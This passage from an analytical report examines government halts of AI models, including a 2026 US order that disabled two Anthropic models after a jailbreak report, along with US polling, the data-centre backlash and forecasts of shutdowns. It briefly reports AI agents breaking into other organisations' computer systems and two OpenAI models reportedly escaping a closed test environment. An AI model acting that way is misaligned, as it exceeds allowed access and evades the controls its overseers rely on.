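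Lutnick's final letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter gave no criteria for reimposing it, and no right to notice or appeal. The halt began and ended through private correspondence, with no published test that Anthropic or any other company could use to predict another one.

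Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has proposed part of such a test. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion.

The order also changed how OpenAI behaved. On 26 June, the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had made government review of new models voluntary and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part in the voluntary review.

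Public anger played no visible part in the halt, and the complaint reached officials in private. The hostility was between the administration and the company. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Whether that quarrel influenced the order is disputed. Security experts, customers and members of Congress did apply public pressure, but mostly to end the halt or make the government explain it.

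### Who started the halts, and how well they were aimed

| Case | Trigger | Who decided, and by what power | What stopped in practice | Length and ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian, and the regulator did not see the full video | California's DMV, under its permit rules | One company's driverless cars | Driverless service never resumed, and the owner stopped funding it |
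| Face recognition, 2019–20 | A campaign for the city bans, George Floyd's murder for the companies | City councils by local law, companies by choice | Use by some cities, sales to police by three firms | Some bans lapsed or were loosened, others remain |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A data breach and privacy concerns | Data-protection authority, under EU law | The whole service in one country | 4 weeks, after new notices and an age check |
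| Grok, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Three governments, under powers over online content | The chatbot's site and app in three countries | 1 to 3 weeks, after xAI restricted image editing |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | A jailbreak report from Amazon | US Commerce Department, under export law | Two models for everyone | 19 days for Fable 5, after a new safeguard and commitments |

Only the halts of face recognition clearly began with the public. Officials started the halts of Cruise, ChatGPT and Anthropic's models. Grok is a mixed case, because victims and campaigners made the images a scandal before governments acted, but those governments might well have blocked such material without an outcry. San Francisco's protests against robotaxis may have made the DMV less patient with Cruise, but they can't explain why it suspended Cruise and not the other company.

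The Cruise halt was the most precisely targeted of the five. The DMV already licensed each company separately, so it could remove the cars with the fault and leave Waymo's on the road. The companies' moratoria on face recognition were narrow in a different way, since they stopped sales only to police, but they did little to reduce the danger because police could buy from other companies.

The other three affected much more than their target. Italy's regulator objected to the handling of personal data, and the whole country lost access to a chatbot. Three governments objected to one image tool, and two of them had switched off Grok's entire site and app before xAI changed the tool. The American order is harder to classify. It named two models and left all others running, which was narrow if the danger lay in abilities that only those two had. An administration official told Axios that no other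 model had reached that level. If the danger was what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated, the order did almost nothing to address it, because models that could do the same thing stayed on sale throughout.

In both Italy and the United States, the restriction affected more people than officials had targeted, partly because of how the company complied. Officials restricted a service for one group, but the company had no way to separate that group from its other users, and neither order allowed time to build one. A regulator who knows this can predict an order's real scope before signing it.

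## Why has the American backlash of 2026 stopped data centres and not AI models?

Public anger has started few of the halts to AI so far, but in 2026 it stopped a good deal of American construction. Towns, counties and one state blocked new data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. On 3 November voters backed limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests. But no one switched off a model as a result, even though that year most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems, and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown.

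### What Americans told pollsters

In late September AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research group at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, and only 8 percent thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared that result with four other national polls from 2026. The share who said AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop, ranged from 55 to 77 percent.

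| Poll | What it asked | Too fast, or slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Should AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should they stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety, keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% | Not published | Not published |
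| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 82% | 59% |

Much of the spread between the polls probably comes from their wording. CBS and Quinnipiac asked similar questions about a week apart, but their results differed by 22 points. Quinnipiac tied the slowdown to a safety evaluation, so people who wanted better testing could agree without wanting to slow the industry permanently. The safety condition also raised support for a complete stop, which 30 percent chose, compared with 12 percent in the CBS poll. After Three Mile Island, Americans likewise favoured a pause until safety questions were settled far more than they favoured closing plants. None of the five polls asked about switching off a model that people already use, so even the 77 percent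 figure is weak evidence of support for that.

The September warnings about AI, described below, didn't obviously change the overall share of people saying "too fast", which was 71 percent in both May (YouGov, 2026) and October. But between the two polls, the share rose from 77 to 82 percent among Democrats and fell from 68 to 59 percent among Republicans. The comparison is rough, because the October poll covered only registered voters and counted people who didn't know. Still, those differences in method are unlikely to have pushed the parties in opposite directions. Some Republicans may have followed President Trump, who came out against a slowdown between the polls.

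AI use grew throughout this period. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in the summer of 2024, and about a quarter used them every day. Yet 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, and 40 percent expected it to harm society over the next 20 years, while 16 percent expected it to do good. The share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI had risen from 62 to 67 percent. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older adults do, and 48 percent of them expected AI to harm society. If people feared AI mainly because it was unfamiliar, as Slovic's work might suggest, heavy users should be less worried than other people.

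Polls also disagree about how much Americans care. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September survey of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The survey was for a group founded by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had spent money to defeat. The group had no reason to want AI in last place, which makes the finding more believable. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) cites a national poll after the November election in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. People can call an issue crucial when a pollster asks about it alone and still rank it below a dozen others. The November question also included data centres, which many voters connected with their electricity bills.

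### The turn against data centres

Opinion about data centres changed much faster than opinion about AI. In three separate polling series, opinion on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). By August, 75 percent of respondents to a survey by the news site Heatmap opposed a data centre near them and only about 15 percent were in favour (Alexander, 2026, *American opposition to AI grows*). Americans were less willing to live near a data centre than near a nuclear plant.

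Politicians followed the public. A Democratic pollster whom Alexander quotes called the movement "very much a bottom up, organic" one. By late August it had "transformed the midterm election landscape" (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*) and had prompted Trump to defend the industry. Candidates of both parties used "data center" as an insult. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on construction. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed data centres, moved to restrict them over the summer.

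By then local opposition was already costing developers money. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion in total, that opponents had blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year.

### What states and towns stopped

Maine's legislature voted to bar data centres of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027, which would have been the first statewide moratorium. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in Jay. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*, Mills said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed one with that exception.

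On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environment department to stop processing certain permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more. The order has no end date and is narrower than the one-year construction ban described in news coverage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that the order does not affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary permit from the state can go ahead. Applications that the department had already accepted as complete can also proceed. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) lists exemptions for manufacturing, research, education and medical care, and for Empire AI, the state's AI research consortium.

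The pause lasts until another state agency finishes a study of data centres' effects on energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. Hochul estimates that this will take about one year, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Developers cannot meet this condition for restarting themselves, because only the state can finish the study. It is also unclear whether a governor may suspend permits this way, and a court may have to decide.

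Local governments moved earlier and in larger numbers. In early August, Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) found that most states had at least one city or county trying to pause construction. The totals vary with what people count. S&P Global cited a July report by the Bipartisan Policy Center that identified 54 local moratoria. The National League of Cities counted at least 76, including permanent bans and failed attempts, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The law firm Linklaters, in *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*, reported more than 100 adopted moratoria.

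### The votes of 3 November

Reports of the November votes also give different totals. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of certain large developments. Six other places had voted earlier in the year, all in favour of limits, so the total for 2026 up to that day was 46 of 47. One of those six was Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, which voted for a permanent ban in June. The ban's organisers hoped other cities would copy it, according to *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026).

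Definitions explain some of the remaining differences. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes a measure only if the question is about data centres, which might leave out broader rules such as Harwood's. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns that approved outright bans. Bonatesta counts three full bans in Ohio, probably because Ballotpedia treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

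The 40 results differ greatly in what they legally stop.

| Result | Number | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Any new data centre in the town |
| Partial ban | 12 | New data centres above a certain size, or all but a few exceptions |
| Six-month moratorium, all in Maine | 3 | New development until it expires |
| Refusal to open particular land to data centres | 5 | Construction on those sites |
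| New rules or rejected terms | 6 | Nothing outright, but developers face extra steps or costs |
| Advisory vote | 9 | Nothing |

Some reports overlooked the fact that some of the votes were only advisory. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, wrote that voters everywhere but Harwood had banned construction or halted all planned facilities, but all seven votes in Illinois were advisory. Nearly 80 percent of voters in Joliet opposed data centres, yet their city council can still approve one. Even so, such lopsided results are hard for a council to ignore. Across all the measures, 77 percent of voters rejected data centre development.

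None of these halts shut down computing capacity that was already running. New York had hardly any large data centres to begin with (Izaguirre 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*). Ohio and Illinois each have more than 200 in operation, and the votes there did not close them.

The effect on planned capacity is harder to estimate. As of May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid. The state's pause affects only part of that, because some of those projects are exempt, some need no state permit, and others would never have gone ahead. If each of the 31 binding local results kept out one 100-megawatt data centre, roughly the size at which the industry starts calling a site "hyperscale", the total would be about 3 gigawatts. The true figure could be lower, since four of the 31 results came from a single Ohio town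 and some towns may have banned data centres that nobody had proposed. It could also be higher, because many new sites are far larger than 100 megawatts. Together, New York's pause and the local votes may have delayed or displaced between a few gigawatts and about 15, much of which developers can take to another town or state.

### September 2026

Alarm about AI itself peaked in September, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on computers on their own. Agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hendrix. Some of the details did not become public until October. In July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed testing environment, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

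On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported 142 million views on X within about 36 hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded that he thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill humanity within a decade.

Other people had given much the same warning to far smaller audiences. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference: an availability cascade, like the one over Alar, and suspicion of the industry already created by the dispute over data centres. Both could be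 true, and neither requires Coxon to have had better evidence than Leike. People who viewed Coxon's post didn't necessarily agree with it, and the figure in YouGov's polls stayed at 71 percent, which suggests that the post changed what people were talking about more than what they believed.

Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who strongly supports racing China on AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails. Several Democrats called for new laws, but none had passed by early December.

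That weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026), he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. He argued that the pause would have to be limited, or Chinese companies would catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea, at least in principle.

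Trump refused almost at once. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, adding that "negative forces" were raising the subject. His refusal left companies with neither an order to slow down nor an exemption allowing them to do so together. Companies that slowed down together risked breaking the law, and any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to the rest.

Democratic candidates used the president's answer against Republicans. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September, and most of the polls above appeared over the following two weeks. In November voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they could vote on them.

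By early December, neither the federal government nor any state had ordered a deployed AI model withdrawn over the September warnings. No company was known to have taken one down because of them, and the leading companies had kept releasing new models. But withdrawing products would not have addressed every incident. The OpenAI models that reportedly escaped in July were in a test environment, so the risk arose before the public could use them.

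### Why towns could act and nobody stopped a model

A data centre needs land, water, a connection to the power grid and usually several permits. Local governments have a great deal of authority over these approvals, as the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* explains. They can refuse to rezone a field, limit how close a building may stand to houses, or ban data centres altogether. In many places residents can also bypass the council and halt a project by popular vote. More than half of the November measures began as citizens' initiatives, which opponents put on the ballot themselves by collecting signatures.

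A town has no similar power over an AI model. It can stop its own departments from using one, as San Francisco did with face recognition. But the model a Joliet resident uses may run on computers in Virginia or Oregon, and its owner doesn't need Joliet's permission to offer it. Most of the offices that can stop a model are national. The US Commerce Department showed in June that it could do so within hours, but it acted on a private complaint about national security. By September the president, who oversees that department, was publicly opposed to slowing down.

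The number of veto points also affects how often a backlash produces a visible halt. Suppose a hundred towns each have a 10 percent chance of rejecting a data centre. On average ten will reject one, and if they decide independently, the chance that none does is less than one in 30,000. Now suppose one national office decides about a model, and public anger again has a 10 percent chance of stopping it. Nine times out of ten the model goes ahead, even though the public is just as angry and the expected share of the technology that stops is the same. That no model was stopped is therefore weak evidence that Americans are more tolerant of models than of data centres.

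Data centres are also easier to give up. People in Joliet can vote against one and keep using a chatbot that runs somewhere else. Switching off a popular model would affect its users immediately, and about half of American adults now use chatbots. This helps explain how AI could become more popular in the same year that data centres became less so.

Opponents of data centres had allies in both parties, but people worried about AI models had no obvious party to turn to. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Countries that quickly closed working nuclear reactors had a party in government that was ready to do it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. This suggests that a party could gain votes by taking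 a harder line, but the party that controlled the Commerce Department in 2026 did not take one.

### Are data centres a stand-in for AI?

If people vote against data centres because they can't vote against AI, the local halts are an early sign of what might happen to models. But if they object to higher bills, noise and water use, the anger may fade once developers cover those costs.

The reasons people give mostly support the second view. When Fox News asked opponents of data centres in July why they objected, they cited energy and water most often, far ahead of dislike of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77 percent were worried that electricity rates would rise. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people mentioned utility bills and data centres at almost every door he knocked on. Hochul also cited higher bills and strain on natural resources to justify the New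 York pause, according to Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026).

People's stated reasons may not be their real ones, since a complaint about water may sound more respectable at a council meeting than a fear of losing one's job to AI. The measures themselves are better evidence. Four Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Grove City, also in Ohio, will require a public vote on any kind of development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The town of Perry requires certain developers to provide financial guarantees before they get tax breaks. New York exempted its own AI consortium from the pause. People who mainly wanted to stop AI would have little reason to write rules like these.

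The worry about electricity bills also has some basis. In Joliet, the developers of a planned data centre are refusing to pay $587 million in advance to ComEd, the local utility. According to court documents, the payments were meant to keep other customers from having to cover the project's costs.

Still, local harms don't explain everything. Ohio had data centres for years before they provoked dozens of votes. Electricity prices have risen and the buildings have grown, which explains some of the change, but people put up with power stations and warehouses that are also large and noisy. They may be less patient with data centres because they expect so little benefit from AI. European shoppers turned against GM food partly because it offered them nothing, and far more Americans expect AI to harm society than to improve it. Most of the people who did want data centres nearby gave economic reasons,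 above all jobs, and only 11 percent mentioned progress or the future.

The most likely explanation is that concerns about bills and water started the opposition, and dislike of AI left the industry with few defenders. The order of events fits this better than the idea that data centres are a stand-in for AI. Majorities already thought AI was moving too fast in January, before most people opposed data centres, and the shift against data centres came in places that faced new construction. Axios observed that until September the backlash against AI had centred on tangible harms such as lost jobs, deepfakes and power bills. In Lichtenberg's account, anger about data centres even seems to have helped a warning about extinction find an audience, which is the reverse of the usual argument.

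Two proposed statewide measures could better test whether bills are the main objection to data centres. Ballotpedia reports that campaigners in Ohio are aiming for the 2027 ballot with a ban on new data centres above 25 megawatts, which would apply even to a developer that paid all its own costs. Supporters of an initiative in Massachusetts say developers should first have to show that they can build without raising costs or harming communities. If Ohio's voters pass their ban after developers have offered to cover the bills, that explanation will be harder to maintain.

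## How likely is an abrupt political shutdown of deployed AI, and what would trigger it?

The answer depends on how much has to stop. In a product block, a government stops one feature or product in one country while its rivals stay on sale. In a model withdrawal, everyone in a country loses one of the leading models. This happened in the United States in June 2026, when Anthropic said it would "abruptly disable" Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). In a general stop, a major country halts every frontier model at once, which no country has done.

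Some cases fall between a model withdrawal and a product block. Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 took away by far the best-known chatbot of its day, so it makes sense to count it as a model withdrawal. Indonesia's block on Grok in 2026 is closer to a product block, because people there could switch to several comparable rivals.

### What four years of withdrawals can predict

In the four years since ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, there have been two model withdrawals on a strict count, ChatGPT in Italy and Anthropic's models in the United States, or 0.5 a year. If withdrawals occur at random at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). At 0.5 a year, the chance of at least one in the coming year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent.

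Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from one withdrawal in 16 years to nearly two a year, which puts the chance of at least one in the coming year anywhere from 6 to 84 percent. The estimate also changes a lot depending on what counts as a withdrawal.

| What counts as a withdrawal | Cases in four years | Rate per year | Chance of at least one in the coming year |
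|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, Anthropic's models in the US | 2 | 0.5 | 39% |
| The same, plus DeepSeek in Italy and Grok as one episode | 4 | 1 | 63% |
| The same, with each country's block on Grok counted separately | 6 | 1.5 | 78% |
| Only withdrawals in the US | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Only withdrawals that public anger clearly forced | 0 | 0 | No usable estimate |

The 39 percent is the chance of a withdrawal somewhere in the world. The American figure matters more to a business in Chicago, but it rests on a single event. The higher counts may still be too low, because a small country's block on a chatbot gets little coverage abroad.

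The formula also assumes that one withdrawal doesn't affect the chance of the next, but the June 2026 withdrawal probably did. The US government learned that an export-control letter can take a model offline within hours, which makes another letter more likely. But OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers when officials asked, so there was no public release to withdraw. If such requests become routine, formal withdrawals could become rarer even as the government gains more control.

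Officials ordered every halt in this record, and only the blocks on Grok followed a public outcry. Public anger has therefore forced no leading model off the market, or one if we generously count Grok, so the 39 percent is very weak evidence of how likely public anger is to cause a shutdown.

There has been no general stop in four years, but a rate of zero would mean one could never happen. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary year with a stop and one without to the record. After *s* stops in *n* years, the estimated chance of a stop in the next year is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 1 in 6.

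Most of that figure comes from the imaginary cases. On the day ChatGPT launched, when there was no record, the rule would have given a 50 percent chance of a general stop within a year, which nobody believed. It also gives 1 in 6 for anything else that has not happened since 2022, such as a government nationalising every AI company. Some statisticians prefer to add only half an imaginary case for each outcome, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 10.

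Nuclear power has a longer record. About 30 countries have run reactors, most of them for decades, for a total of well over 1,000 country-years. The clearest cases of a country shutting all its reactors because of an accident are Italy, Germany and Japan. Three shutdowns in 1,000 country-years is 0.3 percent a year for one country, or about 3 percent a year for a group of ten. Even these shutdowns were slow, taking 14 months in Japan and 12 years in Germany. Reactors are an imperfect guide to chatbots, but this figure is a better starting point than 1 in 6 because it at least reflects what governments did.

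Product blocks are common enough that another one somewhere in the coming year is close to certain. Harrison cites research that found 61 automated decision systems, such as fraud-detection software, that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020, or about six a year before ChatGPT existed. Many of those systems were much simpler than a modern chatbot, and the governments were mostly cancelling their own projects.

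### Why lists of halted technologies mislead

Collecting more cases of halted technologies would not give a reliable estimate of how often protest stops a technology, because of selection bias. Suppose organised protest meets 200 new technologies and governments halt ten of them. A researcher who studies only those ten will find protest in every case and may conclude that protest stops technologies, although it failed 190 times out of 200. Estimating the frequency would require a list of every technology that met organised protest, and nobody has one. Researchers rarely write case studies of technologies that met protest and carried on, such as telephone masts.

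Harrison's survey has this problem because Harrison deliberately chose technologies that protest might have helped to restrain. The survey can still help show how much protest contributed where a halt did occur, since Harrison estimated how much the protests changed the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Harrison's estimate of the difference protest made, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Specific British emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
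| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard-led test of equipment for dimming sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British experiment in the same field as SCoPEx | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, 1970s | 5–25 |
| Later nuclear arms treaties | 5–15 |
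| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

A difference of 40 points could mean that protest raised the chance of a moratorium on GM crops from 50 percent to 90, or from 5 percent to 45. In the second case, protest made a moratorium nine times as likely, but it still would fail to produce one more often than not. A forecaster needs to know which case applies, and the table doesn't show this.

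Harrison first defined the effect of protest as 100 percent minus the probability that the outcome would have happened without it. In a comment on the essay, Jobst Heitzig objected that this treats an outcome as certain just because it happened, which overstates the effect of protest by an unknown amount. Harrison changed the definition in response.

Mikhail Samin raised a more basic objection, that none of these campaigns faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or governments that thought the technology uniquely important to national competitiveness. Harrison replied that biotech companies had also lobbied heavily, spending over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and that Reagan's advisers and some Swedish politicians had certainly considered nuclear weapons vital. Samin has the stronger argument on money. His figure for American technology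 lobbying in 2023 was $957 million, and although only part of that concerned AI, the total is more than 30 times what biotech spent in an average year.

Hindsight introduces an error in the other direction, because people tend to remember a stopped technology as one that would have failed anyway. Congress cut the funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971 after more than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups lobbied against it. But the project also had severe technical problems and rising costs, so it seldom appears on lists of technologies that the public stopped. Hindsight probably hides fewer cases than selection bias adds. Harrison's largest numbers also tend to come from targets that were easy to give up, such as a university experiment that had barely begun, so they are best treated as upper limits for a product that people already use.

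### What forecasters expected in 2026

The closest expert forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, or about 15 to 20 percent a year. Experts put the chance at 25 percent by 2028 and 75 percent by 2034.

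The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came two days after the survey closed and did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. Some of the more sceptical forecasters argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it. The June order partly supported their argument, though they were probably not thinking of a sudden export control.

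In response to the order, traders on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, gave a 44 percent chance on 4 July that the US government would remove another major model from public access before the end of 2026, according to Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* (2026). A removal of any length would count, whatever its stated purpose, even if it was aimed only at foreigners. One American withdrawal in four years implies a chance of about 12 percent over six months, so the traders' estimate was nearly four times the historical rate.

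Those prices deserve little weight. Only about $5,500 had changed hands, so a single trader could have moved the price. Prices in related markets are also hard to reconcile. Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?* stood at 31 percent, and Orrery's *US Government removes public access to a major Chinese AI model* stood at 22 percent on less than $25 of trading. If those two risks were independent, the chance of at least one removal would be 46 percent, which is more than traders gave to all the major developers together. The prices are consistent only if traders expected the removals to happen together or thought other American companies faced almost no risk.

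In mid-June, a barely used Manifold market, *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release*, gave a 20 percent chance that OpenAI would do either under government pressure by the end of the year. About two weeks later, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which arguably met the condition. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) gave a 10 percent chance that the government would acquire a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. They may still be right about a formal veto, but the Commerce Department stopped a frontier model without one.

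In another Polymarket market, which got more attention in the autumn, traders on 10 October gave a 40 percent chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). A company that pauses training can keep selling its existing models, so the price shows how seriously traders took the September warnings but not whether they expected anyone to lose access to a model.

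### Can anyone stop a general-purpose technology?

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that resistance to general-purpose technologies eventually fails. These are technologies that spread through the whole economy and make other inventions possible, as electricity did, and he writes that for them "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan's rulers shut out most of the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactures, but all three eventually gave way. Harrison's essay replies to the book and quotes it at length.

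Harrison answers that 300 years is a long time for a failed policy to last. Harrison adds that electricity and printing began with individual tinkerers, while a handful of very large companies build frontier models, so it may be easier to find someone to stop. The first reply is stronger here because Suleyman's examples concern who ends up with a technology after generations, and a government can switch off a model for three weeks without contradicting any of them. His argument is a reason to expect AI halts to end, but it doesn't bear on whether they begin.

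Heninger takes nearly the opposite view in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. No nuclear plant started in the United States after 1978 was finished until 2023, because regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer profitable. This happened without a war, an economic collapse or a police state, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger thinks regulation could stifle AI in the same undramatic way. The research would not necessarily move abroad, because innovation depends on clusters of people, capital and institutions that are hard to rebuild elsewhere. Only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, for example, although many more could have built them.

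Heninger concedes that most technologies never face a ban and that successful bans take a concerted effort. More importantly for deployed AI, Heninger also concedes that preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread, because other countries can copy a technology much more easily once it exists. Human cloning and geoengineering, two of the better examples of halted technologies, had hardly any users when opposition stopped them. The argument therefore supports gradual restrictions on future models better than a sudden halt of present ones.

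Klee expects something more abrupt. In an essay for a contest about when human-level AI would arrive, Klee predicted that a less capable system would first cause a "highly publicized mishap", and that the backlash would delay human-level AI by decades. Klee imagines a school security system that won't unlock the doors during a shooting, or an AI that imitates a populist commentator and convinces people that a school is full of paedophiles, leading a mob to attack the school. Klee's precedent is Three Mile Island, after which American regulators authorised no new reactor until 2012.

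American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the accident, so Three Mile Island is weaker support than Klee assumes. Later AI incidents also count against the prediction. A robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, Grok publicly generated images of real people undressed, and AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. All were heavily publicised and led to some response, but none obviously delayed the development of better models. Klee could fairly reply that nobody has yet blamed AI for a large number of deaths in a single event. Klee's imagined cases also end in new rules, such as identity checks, liability for harmful speech and compulsory human overrides, which Klee says would not be "death knells" for AI. The essay holds up better as a forecast of heavier regulation after a mishap.

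Klee also addresses the common objection that a Western halt would hand the lead to China. The Chinese government has repeatedly sacrificed growth to keep control, as in its crackdown on technology companies, and might suppress AI if it saw it as a rival power. This is plausible, but China would have to reach that view at about the same time as Western governments, and US officials can't count on that.

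### Why one model is easier to stop than all of them

When ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy and Fable 5 in the United States, most people could switch to another model, so officials could act within hours at little political risk. Shutting down all models would leave users with nothing comparable. Similarly, Germany closed its nuclear reactors, while France, which depended on its reactors far more, kept them running. Chatbot use is also growing, so the political risk of a general shutdown rises each year.

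An abrupt shutdown is possible even when people depend on a technology. On 11 September 2001 the United States ordered every civilian aircraft in its airspace to land, and airlines resumed flights only two days later. In 1955 the Surgeon General suspended all polio vaccination for about a week, even though the summer epidemics were approaching. In both cases officials feared that any plane or batch might be dangerous and could not yet tell which ones were. A general shutdown of AI is most plausible in a similar emergency, for example if an attacker had found a way to take over every leading model at once. It would probably last days, because people's dependence on AI would push officials to end it.

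Rivalry with China makes a general shutdown less likely. President Trump gave it as his reason for refusing a slowdown in September, and it would be the first argument against any general stop. But rivalry also makes Washington more likely to cut off a particular model, because the June order rested on fear of foreign military intelligence too. Countries sometimes give up strategically valuable technology, as Sweden did with nuclear weapons, though Sweden had not finished building one.

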